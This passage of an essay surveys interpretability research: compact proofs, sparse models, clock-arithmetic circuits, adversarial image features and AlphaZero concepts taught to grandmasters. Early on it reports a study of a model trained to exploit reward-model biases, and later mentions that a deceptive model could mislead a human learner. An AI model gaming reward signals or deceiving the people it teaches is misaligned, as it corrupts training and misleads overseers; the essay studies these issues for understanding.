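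Their main argument is about compression. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If a paragraph could fully capture what the model does, it should be possible to make the model far smaller. A paragraph that captures only the general pattern leaves out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can identify and adjust without tracing circuits.

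The natural reply is that an explanation needs only as much detail as its purpose requires. Ameisen and colleagues already work this way when they group features according to the claim they want to test. A few arrows are enough to show whether Haiku uses Texas as an intermediate step in reaching Austin. The compression argument applies to an explanation that could replace the model on every input, and the Dallas diagram could not be used to find even the capital of France. The diagram can be short although the model is large, because most of the model handles other prompts.

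The problem of unusual cases is harder to answer. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which are programs that score answers during training. These biases included higher scores for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself and for recipes that contain chocolate. Features for the biases were active in every conversation the team tested. When the model wrote a poem, suppressing these features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48 to 12 per cent. A short explanation is enough for the results so far: the model represents the biases whenever it talks to a user, and acts on them.

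But when a user asked for the best ingredient for soup and the model answered "chocolate", most of the support for that answer came from features that are active in ordinary recipes. These features promoted chocolate directly, probably because training had built in the habit. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so the short explanation identified a real cause but missed the stronger one. The team found that only by tracing a second graph, and they had the advantage of knowing about the biases in advance.

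How well the reply works therefore depends on the question. A short explanation can show that a particular mechanism exists, but establishing that a model contains no dangerous mechanism requires accounting for everything the explanation leaves out. Lindsey and colleagues accept this limit and say that if their current method found no problem in a model, that would be only very modest evidence of safety. Hendrycks and Hiscott's alternative has the same difficulty, because a summary of activity across many neurons also omits unusual cases.

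Comparing models with other complex systems doesn't settle the question either. In an overview published on Neuronpedia, Jack Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath also call AI models complex systems and compare them to living organisms. Biologists have explained many mechanisms, such as how blood carries oxygen, without fully explaining any organism.

### Measuring the length of an explanation

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turns explanations of a model into proofs, which makes it possible to measure how much accuracy an explanation loses as it gets shorter. Each proof guarantees a minimum accuracy for the model, and its length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it.

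"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" covers 151 tiny models trained to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The models all work in much the same way: an attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies the number it attends to most. The longest proof doesn't use this one-sentence explanation and runs the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs. The shorter proofs use more and more of it to avoid checking cases separately.

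| Proof | Operations (approx.) | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the division of the model into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The first shortening makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by less than five percentage points. The next makes it only 16 times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points, even though the models' actual accuracy is unchanged.

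The loss comes from small parts of the computation that the explanation treats as noise. They hardly matter in practice because they largely cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the worst case in anything it doesn't cover. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices (tables of weights the model multiplies together) one by one, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They speculate that there may often be no short explanation of why such errors stay small. If so, even a model made entirely of understandable mechanisms could lack a short explanation that guarantees its behaviour.

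*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it tests an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. But these models had one layer and no MLP, and Gross and colleagues learned nothing qualitatively new about them from the proofs. A proof must also cover the worst case, while someone trying to understand a model may be content to know what it usually does.

### Training models that are easier to explain

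Another option is to build models that have shorter explanations. The circuit for closing quotation marks came from a model that Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained for this purpose. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand could be nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

One of their circuits, with only seven nodes and four connections, shows that a short explanation can predict unusual cases. The model has to predict whether a Python list ends with one closing bracket or two. One component detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages its signal over all the preceding text. A second head responds to a high average, which indicates that one list is inside another, and the model then outputs two closing brackets.

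An average shrinks as the text gets longer, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long lists. It did, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The explanation therefore revealed an unusual case where the model fails, although Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument would suggest otherwise. However, the task was chosen for its simplicity.

For a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but text prediction worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gives both smaller circuits and better prediction, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A terabyte holds about 500 billion weights at two bytes each, roughly ten thousand times as many. They also describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and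 think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They have begun training sparse models as readable stand-ins for ordinary ones, but the results are preliminary.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the approach to single weights. In sparse models, a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models. But readers would still have to work out how the weights combine.

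### Checking without reading

Mathematicians have had explanations of this kind for decades. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing the problem to well over a thousand cases, which they checked by computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner used a proof-checking program to confirm their own complete version of the proof. A mathematician can understand any single step, but nobody reads them all. The checks give people good reason to believe the theorem, but not a short explanation of why it is true.

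The proof that tries every input to a tiny model gives the same kind of assurance, since it guarantees the model's accuracy without explaining how the model works. If researchers could extend machine checking to large models, a circuit too long to follow might not matter so much, because people would need to understand only the claim and trust the checker. The four-colour theorem suits machine checking because its statement involves only maps and colours. The claim "this model never deceives its users" is much harder to state precisely enough for a machine to check. If a claim about a model could be stated only with an alien concept, people could confirm that the proof was valid without knowing what it had proved.

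## Two kinds of feature that looked alien: clock arithmetic and unnoticed image patterns

When nobody can explain a feature, its concept may be alien, or people may not yet have thought of the right idea. Two well-studied cases help separate these possibilities. In one, a small network adds numbers by a method its investigators had not expected. In the other, image classifiers use patterns that people do not notice.

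### Addition modulo 113

In arithmetic modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0, as the hours do on a clock. Adding 50 and 80 gives 130, which is 17 more than 113, so the answer is 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) to do these sums. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 51 follows 50. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually answered nearly all the others correctly, which it could not have done by memorising answers.

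The network stored each number as a list of 128 values that had no obvious meaning individually. But activity throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased, so the researchers applied a Fourier transform, a standard technique for rewriting a sequence as a sum of waves of different frequencies. A sequence of 113 values can contain 56 frequencies. The stored lists substantially used only six of them, and the rest of the network used only five, which complete 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 cycles over the 113 numbers. In a blog post about the project, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Neel Nanda explains that if the network had not used waves, all 56 frequencies should have appeared about equally.

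The waves encode angles. A cosine wave and a sine wave of the same frequency give the two coordinates of a point on a circle, so the network places every number on a circle, once for each frequency. At a frequency of *k* cycles, the number *n* has the angle *wn*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. To add *a* and *b*, the network goes through three steps:

1. It looks up the cosine and sine of *wa* and of *wb*.
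2. It combines them into the cosine and sine of *w*(*a* + *b*), using two identities from school trigonometry: cos(*wa* + *wb*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*, and sin(*wa* + *wb*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*.
3. It gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

Completing a full turn of the circle has the same effect as subtracting 113, so there is no separate subtraction step. When the numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle once, each is 360/113, or about 3.19, degrees further round than the last. The angles for 50 and 80 are 159.3 and 254.9 degrees, which add up to 414.2. Subtracting a full turn of 360 degrees leaves 54.2, the angle for 17. The angles for 130 and 17 also coincide at all the other frequencies.

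With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. At 14 cycles, 25 scores 0.998 and the correct answer, 17, scores 1. At 35 cycles, 25 scores −0.990 while 17 still scores 1, so the two scores add up to about 0.01 for 25 and 2 for 17.

The waves could have been a side effect of some other method, so Nanda and colleagues tested their account by altering the network's computation. They replaced its final scores with a sum of five cosine waves, one for each key frequency. This sum matched 95 per cent of the variation in the original scores and cut the error on unseen pairs to about a fifth. Keeping only the key frequencies in the scores also cut the error, by 70 per cent. But when they removed the parts of the last hidden layer that carry those frequencies, the network did worse than random guessing. Four more networks with different random starting weights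 used the same method, with three or four frequencies each.

Nanda later wrote that people often overrate this result, that real models are far more complicated, and that the project didn't fully explain even this model. Still, the main mechanism is clear, and it uses only concepts people already have. Mathematicians have used angles and these identities for centuries, though it was surprising to find them in a network that adds whole numbers.

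### Other networks, other methods

Some networks solve the same problem in ways that are harder to recognise. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59. They used the name "Clock" for the method that Nanda and colleagues had found. It depends on multiplication, which the network's attention mechanism can perform. When they weakened or removed that mechanism, networks tended to use another method, the "Pizza".

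A Pizza network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The average lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre that depends on the sum. On a 12-hour clock face, for example, 1 and 3 average to a point towards 2, while 7 and 9 average to a point towards 8. Both points are on the line through 2 and 8, and both pairs add up to 4 on the clock. The network identifies the line by taking absolute values, which are the same for opposite directions.

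Unlike the Clock, this method can't tell some sums apart using a single circle. On a 12-hour clock, 5 and 11 are opposite each other, as are 6 and 12, so both pairs average to the centre even though their sums are 4 and 6. Networks make up for this by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network only one circle, it answered 32.8 per cent of sums correctly, compared with 91.4 per cent with three.

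This weakness also provides a test, because a network using the Pizza method should give correct answers scores that depend on how far apart the two numbers are. The scores showed this pattern in the network without attention but not in the ordinary one. With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in scores in the network without attention, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula. Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza "less intuitive, but comprehensible", and a reader who has followed the clock-face example can probably agree.

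Zhong and colleagues could not explain every network, however. Only 34 per cent of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, and the researchers left those methods for later study. All of the others added perfectly, though some may have narrowly missed the strict threshold for a circle.

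Later work has found descriptions that cover more cases. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several other numbers. Each frequency in the network similarly narrows down the answer, and together they determine it. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same waves and identities in a diffusion model (a type of image generator) that adds numbers presented as pictures.

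Multiplication is more revealing because the first attempt to describe how networks do it failed. When researchers applied the usual Fourier transform to networks that multiply modulo a prime number, they found every frequency in use. This suggested that the method was harder to interpret than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the large number of frequencies to the choice of waves. Ordinary waves suit addition, and replacing each number with its discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed base must be raised to produce it, turns multiplication into addition.

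For example, the base 3 works modulo 7. Dividing 3² = 9 by 7 leaves a remainder of 2, and dividing 3³ = 27 by 7 leaves 6. Multiplying 2 by 6 then corresponds to adding the exponents 2 and 3 to get 5. Both 3⁵ = 243 and 2 × 6 = 12 leave a remainder of 5. When the paper's analysis put the numbers in order of their exponents, only a few frequencies remained and the neurons fell into clean groups by frequency. The network was doing clock arithmetic on the exponents. Its weights were the same under both analyses, but only the analysis ordered by exponent gave a short description of them.

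### A sudden gain after gradual change

The network that added modulo 113 fitted its training pairs after about 1,400 passes through the data, but its accuracy on other pairs became nearly perfect only after about 10,000. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Anyone looking only at the network's answers would have concluded that it learned the method suddenly.

The network's internals changed gradually. Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies mattered, they took two measurements throughout training. First, they kept only the key frequencies in the network's output and measured the error, which began to fall well before accuracy on unseen pairs improved. Second, they removed the key frequencies and measured the error on the training pairs. That error rose between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, so the network was coming to rely on angles even for sums it had already memorised.

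The jump came later, while the network was losing its memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), summarising the work, explains that the memorised answers had acted as noise that drowned out the general method. Training also penalised large weights, and the angle method needs less total weight than thousands of memorised sums, so the network kept moving towards it even though its training error was already low.

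Both measurements rely on frequencies that the researchers identified in the finished network, so neither shows that a careful observer would have seen the jump coming. The researchers point out that an observer could instead test all 56 frequencies in turn, but would still have to know to test frequencies. Even with this knowledge, the researchers had no way to predict when the jump would happen.

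The finding also concerns one small network during training, not a series of ever larger models. In his blog post, Nanda speculates that big models may consist of many circuits that each form abruptly, and that their overall error may fall smoothly only because the circuits form at different times. If so, the smooth fall in overall error could hide the sudden appearance of a particular ability.

### Image patterns that people do not notice

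A classifier may label a photograph of a dog "cat" after someone has altered the pixels too slightly for people to see. Researchers call such images adversarial examples, and many had treated them as accidents of imperfect networks. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the alterations often change real evidence, because photographs of cats contain faint patterns that help predict the label "cat" on new photographs too. Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label, not just features like ears or a tail.

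Their definition makes this precise. Suppose there are two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and let *f*(*x*) measure how strongly a pattern is present in image *x*, on a scale with an average of zero. The pattern is useful if *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive after an adversary has made the most damaging small change it can to every image. A useful, non-robust feature is one that predicts the label on untouched images but fails once the adversary intervenes. (Ilyas and colleagues count any such measurement as a feature, whether or not a network uses it. Their experiments, however, concern patterns that networks do use.)

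To test whether these patterns carry real information, they built training sets whose labels look wrong. For example, they might slightly alter a photograph of a dog until an existing classifier called it a cat, then label it "cat", although people would still see a dog. They did this to every training image, trained a new network on the results, and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

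In one version, they chose each new label at random. In the other, they followed a fixed rule, for example labeling every dog as a cat. They used two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and a reduced form of ImageNet.

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
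| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10 per cent. The last row is the most striking, because a network that learned from what people see in those images would learn to call dogs cats, and so get ordinary photographs wrong. The actual network scored 43.7 per cent, so it must have learned from something else in the images.

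The patterns do not seem to be peculiar to one network either. Ilyas and colleagues used a single classifier to alter images, then trained networks of five designs on them. The classifier's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from the altered images, as one would expect if those designs had picked up the same patterns.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such features, nobody can expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. If that holds whatever people try, the features are alien in the strict sense. But the experiment shows only that people don't notice the patterns, and nobody in it received tools or lessons. The paper's abstract calls the features "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", but the "thus" is justified only if people can't come to understand what they can't see. People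 understand ultraviolet light without seeing it, and they can photograph the ultraviolet markings on flowers that bees respond to.

### What the patterns might be

In August 2019 the journal *Distill* published several replies, along with a response from Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), *Discussion and Author Responses*. One reply, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), raised the possibility that visible evidence had slipped into the altered images. In the random version, an image's visible content has no connection with its new label, so even a slight push towards looking like a cat could teach a network something. Goh estimated that this leakage explained at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88 per cent accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues accept that such leakage is possible, but answer that the fixed rule controls for it, because the visible evidence there points firmly to the wrong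 class.

Some adversarial examples may involve no meaningful pattern. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed examples that exploit errors in one classifier instead of properties of the data. They do not fool other networks, and new networks cannot learn to classify by training on them. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never meant to exclude such cases. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) includes both examples that exploit patterns in the data and examples that do not, and calls the latter "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in a particular set of weights. Such a bug can make a network behave very strangely without involving any concept, familiar or alien.

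*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that even the patterns that do predict labels don't count as real features. Its test is whether networks can learn good general representations of images from these patterns alone, as they should if the patterns were as useful as ordinary image features. However, a pattern could fail this test and still drive the classifier that uses it, which is what matters for explaining that classifier.

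Two papers from 2025 look for the cause in superposition, where a network's features have overlapping directions. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) notes that ResNet-18, a common classifier, derives scores for 1,000 classes from only 512 dimensions. When such a network reads feature *j*, it obtains

*a*ⱼ + the sum of *a*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ) over all other features *i*

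where *a* is a feature's activity, *v* is its direction and *v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ is the overlap between two directions. Suppose ten other features each overlap with the "cat" feature by 0.1. Raising each of them by 0.5 adds 0.5 to the reading for "cat", although nothing resembling a cat is present. Natural images rarely activate such a combination, but an adversary can.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) compared ordinary classifiers with others trained to resist attack. In the ordinary classifiers, clean images activated relatively few features with little interference, while adversarial images activated many interfering features. In the resistant ones, both kinds of image activated relatively few features. Average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary classifiers.

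If superposition is the whole explanation, the altered dog image needs no hidden "cat" pattern, only small pushes to many features, each of which might be familiar. But superposition would also have to explain why a second network, trained only on altered images, can recognise ordinary cats. If the overlaps between features were arbitrary, the second network would have different ones and would learn nothing useful, so the overlaps would have to arise from the training data in much the same way in both networks. The comparison also doesn't prove that interference causes the weakness, because training a network to resist attack changes many other things about it.

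In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess how a machine had classified adversarial images. People could do this for some images but not others, and they were more accurate on the last trial than on the first. Many of the images contained bold, visible patterns, so the result provides little evidence about alterations too faint to see. But it suggests that a machine's odd label can make sense to someone who tries to anticipate it.

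Some patterns have ordinary descriptions. Engstrom and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a moderately accurate classifier supplied the labels. Such a classifier might associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse on grass "frog". The label looks absurd to a person, but the clue behind it, a green background, is easy to describe. A new network trained on these labels would learn the same association and do fairly well on real frogs.

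### When a human idea shortens the description

These cases suggest that a better test than first impressions is whether any human idea makes the description of a feature much shorter while keeping it accurate. Without the idea of angles, an accurate description of the adding network would have to list thousands of weights, or the activity of its 512 neurons on 12,769 pairs. With it, five frequencies and a few lines of trigonometry account for 95 per cent of the variation in the scores. Discrete logarithms do the same for multiplication. The accuracy requirement rules out descriptions that are short only because they are vague. Nanda and colleagues checked the accuracy of their short description by substituting it for parts of the network.

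Other researchers in the *Distill* exchange trained classifiers on only the high-frequency components of images, the fine detail that looks meaningless to people, and the classifiers still learned to recognise ordinary objects. "High-frequency detail" isn't an adequate explanation of what they learned, because it locates the useful patterns without helping anyone predict whether a given image will count as a cat. The patterns themselves still need a description. Engstrom and colleagues credit Goh's pictures of non-robust features in simple linear models as a first step towards one.

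Most non-robust features have no short description yet, and neither do Zhong and colleagues' non-circular networks. That alone doesn't make them alien, since the multiplying networks had no short description either until someone tried discrete logarithms. But arithmetic may be an unusually favourable subject, because mathematicians had worked out the necessary ideas long before anyone trained a network. *A Toy Model of Universality* calls Fourier transforms "elegant, but specific to the modular addition task", and there is no comparable theory for photographs of cats and dogs.

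Alternatively, a non-robust feature might consist of thousands of small regularities, such as a slight tendency for one patch of an image to be redder than its neighbour. A person could understand each regularity but couldn't keep enough of them in mind to recognise a cat. The feature would then look like an alien concept, but the obstacle would be the number of regularities rather than any single idea that people lack.

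## Unfamiliar but learnable: AlphaZero's chess concepts taught to grandmasters

The experiments on image patterns included no lessons, so it is hard to say what people could have learned. In chess, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, which plays better than any person, and taught them to four grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*). After the lessons, all four found more of AlphaZero's moves. Olah had hoped people might learn from AlphaGo Zero in a similar way.

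AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found many human chess concepts in its network. Schut and colleagues later looked for concepts that people lack, the set C_M \ C_H in the earlier notation. Chess suits this search because ratings identify the best human players, and researchers can test what those players have learned by giving them new positions.

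### A direction that explains a plan

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the search explores the consequences before choosing a line, a sequence of moves and replies. The search also records worse lines. Schut and colleagues assume that AlphaZero chooses one line over another because of some concept, and that this concept corresponds to a direction *v* in the network's activations.

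Let *z*⁺ₜ be the activations after *t* moves of the preferred line, and *z*⁻ₜ the activations after *t* moves of a worse one. The direction has to satisfy

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every *t*

where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results, as in the colour example. Of the directions that qualify, the method favours one with few nonzero coordinates.

Suppose a layer had only three neurons. After the first move, their activations are (2, 5, 1) in the preferred line and (2, 3, 4) in the worse one. After the second move, they are (3, 6, 2) and (4, 4, 2). The direction (0, 1, 0) qualifies because the preferred line scores higher along it after both moves, 5 against 3 and then 6 against 4. The direction (1, 0, 0) fails because the preferred line scores lower along it after the second move, 3 against 4.

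Schut and colleagues searched layers with 16,384 neurons, so many directions could qualify. They added worse lines that branch off later in the plan, each of which could rule out more directions. For a concept that a plan avoids, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

They applied the method to positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, a gap at which the stronger player should score about 61 per cent. In *Alignment and Interpretability*, a talk about her work on the study, Kim (2023) describes both versions as already superhuman, so their disagreements point to ideas that AlphaZero learned late.

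### Filters for teachability and novelty

A direction that meets these conditions might still represent a familiar concept or fit only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore applied two filters before showing anything to grandmasters.

The researchers first checked whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that could already play chess but chose the same move as the final version on fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's test positions. They trained it to imitate the final version on some positions that exemplified the concept, then tested it on others. As a control, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

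Students improved much more with the concept's own examples. After 50 passes through a small set of them, a student had improved as much as it would have in 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. But these students also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did, so the examples seem to have taught something about good chess in general as well as the concept.

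The second filter compared AlphaZero's games with games between human grandmasters. Schut and colleagues ran positions from both through AlphaZero's network and recorded the activations. In one late layer, the activations spanned 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. The positions in AlphaZero's games were no more varied by the same measure, so the difference arose inside the network.

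They then tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the main directions in each set of games:

novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

For example, if the activations from human games all lay in a plane and some from AlphaZero's games lay above it, a direction pointing out of the plane would have a high novelty score. A concept passed if its score stayed positive however many main directions the researchers used. This measure is reasonable, but it is based on the games people have played, which don't show everything they know, so an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get to use could also pass.

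The teachability stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates, and the novelty filter removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving 17 or 18 of every thousand original candidates.

### Four grandmasters and thirteen concepts

The four players were all former or current world champions, in the top 0.004 per cent of internationally ranked players. Each received three or four concepts that no other player saw. They first tried to solve four puzzles for each concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions without being given a name or description of the concept. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Schut and colleagues randomly assigned puzzles to the first or last test, which prevents a systematic difference in difficulty, but with so few puzzles the difficulty could still differ by chance.

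| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

(Schut and colleagues report the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would be correct for a score of 7 out of 16.) Together the players solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before the lesson and 47 per cent after it.

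In one of the puzzles, White has to decide where to put a bishop. The grandmaster moved it to e3, a natural square from which it helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved it to g5, where a black pawn can attack it by advancing to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, so White seems to have wasted a move.

But the black pawn is now on h6, and its advance has left Black's king more exposed. A few moves later, AlphaZero gives up its queen, by convention worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. Human players sometimes sacrifice a queen for an immediate gain such as checkmate, but here White gets no such gain and goes on improving the position of its other pieces. White has the better game, but would be losing if the pawn were not on h6.

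In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice near its own king. The grandmaster called the pawn move "not natural". This player solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

### How much the players learned

Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. Even the least spread-out changes consistent with these results would give a standard error of about 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. The improvement is probably real, but the evidence is modest, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

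The cause of the improvement is less clear. The players may have learned the separate concepts, or they may have learned that strange-looking moves are often correct in these puzzles. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility and reply that players at this level routinely look for non-obvious ideas. That is plausible, but the experiment on grandmasters had no control like the one for the student networks, since no second group of players studied random AlphaZero moves for the same length of time. The networks' lessons also improved their play on unrelated positions, so some of the players' gain may well be general too.

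A player can also find the right move for the wrong reason. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the preprint of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) count a correct move as wrong if the player's reasoning was wrong, which reduces the problem of lucky guesses. But the reasoning could only be checked against AlphaZero's moves, because nobody has a definition of the concept. Schut and colleagues roughly describe it as White exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes, and admit that it may not be clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common.

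Grandmasters already knew how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen. The surprise was combining these ideas in positions where doing so goes against human principles. The study therefore supports a fairly limited claim: AlphaZero uses some concepts that the best human players lacked, and the players could learn at least part of some of them from four examples per concept, which makes those concepts unfamiliar rather than alien.

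Less expert people might need far more help. Kim says she spent hours, if not days, trying to understand the concept behind the bishop move, even though she had helped run the study.

### The concepts that never reached the players

Schut and colleagues selected the study's concepts for being teachable, and they even treat teachability as part of what makes something a concept. The eight successes out of thirteen therefore can't show that most of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts are learnable. If AlphaZero uses alien concepts, this selection probably removed them before any grandmaster saw them.

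The 97.6 per cent of candidate concepts that were discarded are a mixture that nobody has sorted, so the figure is not an estimate of how many concepts are alien. Schut and colleagues attribute the loss to the way they chose the student network, so many candidates may have dropped out for lack of a suitable student. Others may have been noise, or may have applied to only one position.

The student was also a poor stand-in for a person because it was an earlier version of the same program. It might learn concepts that no human could, or fail to learn some that a human could. An alien concept could therefore have passed the filter and ended up among the five on which players did not improve. The preprint allows that some concepts may be intrinsically hard for people. But only one player tried each concept, for a short time, and we can't tell much from a single failed lesson about whether a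 better one would have worked.

Two more choices narrowed the selection. The method finds only concepts that lie along a direction and motivate a plan. According to Kim, Lisa Schut, a former chess champion, also went through the surviving concepts by hand to make sure they weren't silly. This check was sensible because the world champions had only a few hours to spare, but an alien concept might well look silly to a strong player. To estimate how common alien concepts are, researchers would need to sample from everything that affects AlphaZero's play and try to teach the sample unfiltered. Most of those lessons would probably fail for reasons other than the concept being alien.

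A later study of a different chess network gives another reason not to generalise from the thirteen. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but in deeper layers this fell to between 50 and 65 per cent. Lomasov and colleagues use the word "alien" loosely to describe the deeper representations. The drop suggests that those layers rely less on the human concepts tested, or encode them differently. It doesn't show whether a player could learn what is there instead.

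### A model as the teacher

The grandmasters could not ask AlphaZero why their own moves were worse. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that a language model should teach its concepts in conversation, tracking what the student knows and adjusting the lesson. They imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvres, then set puzzles just beyond the player's ability and answer questions about them. They also suggest coining words for machine concepts, so that teacher and student can refer to them.

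Their paper argues for a research programme and reports no experiment, but it includes a test of understanding. After a lesson on a machine concept, the student predicts whether the concept applies to new cases, and the score is the share of correct predictions. For example, if the concept is a model's standard for a good answer, the student might learn that the model gives higher ratings to flowery language, then predict how it will rate new answers.

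This is close to the test that labelling software runs on language models, except that a person replaces the second model. It is also stricter in one respect than the grandmasters' final test, in which every puzzle was an example of a concept they had studied, so they never had to recognise a position where the concept did not apply. A player who had merely learned to try odd moves would do badly on such positions. When researchers can't obtain *f* directly, Kim and colleagues would use practical results instead, such as whether a chess player's rating rises.

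Better teaching would make failure more informative, because a concept that students still can't learn from a patient and adaptive teacher is a stronger candidate for an alien one. But the teacher has to explain the concept honestly and accurately. Kim and colleagues accept that a deceptive model could mislead its student, and they recommend inspecting a model's internals directly where the stakes are high. Even an honest model may be unable to explain why it behaves as it does. Kim and colleagues also suggest using language models as cheap stand-ins for human students while developing the method. This would bring back the problem with AlphaZero's student network, since a language model might learn concepts that people can't.

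### Hours per concept

Even if every concept were learnable, there might be too many to learn. According to the preprint, each player was allotted two hours for the first test, one hour for studying AlphaZero's solutions and two hours for the final test. With three or four concepts per player, each concept got 15 to 20 minutes of study, or 75 to 100 minutes including the tests. The four players were allotted 20 hours in total and improved on eight concepts, an average of two and a half hours per improvement.

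At that rate, someone working 2,000 hours a year could make progress on 800 concepts a year, and would need 1,250 years to work through a program with a million unfamiliar concepts. A team could divide the work, as with a feature dictionary, but each member would understand only a fraction of the concepts.

The real figure is probably much worse. Some of the best chess players in the world still missed more than half the puzzles after the lesson. Kim says coaches of such players spend weeks, months or sometimes years teaching them one new thing. At a month per concept, a grandmaster would learn about 360 in a thirty-year career.

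## What a language model can and cannot put into words

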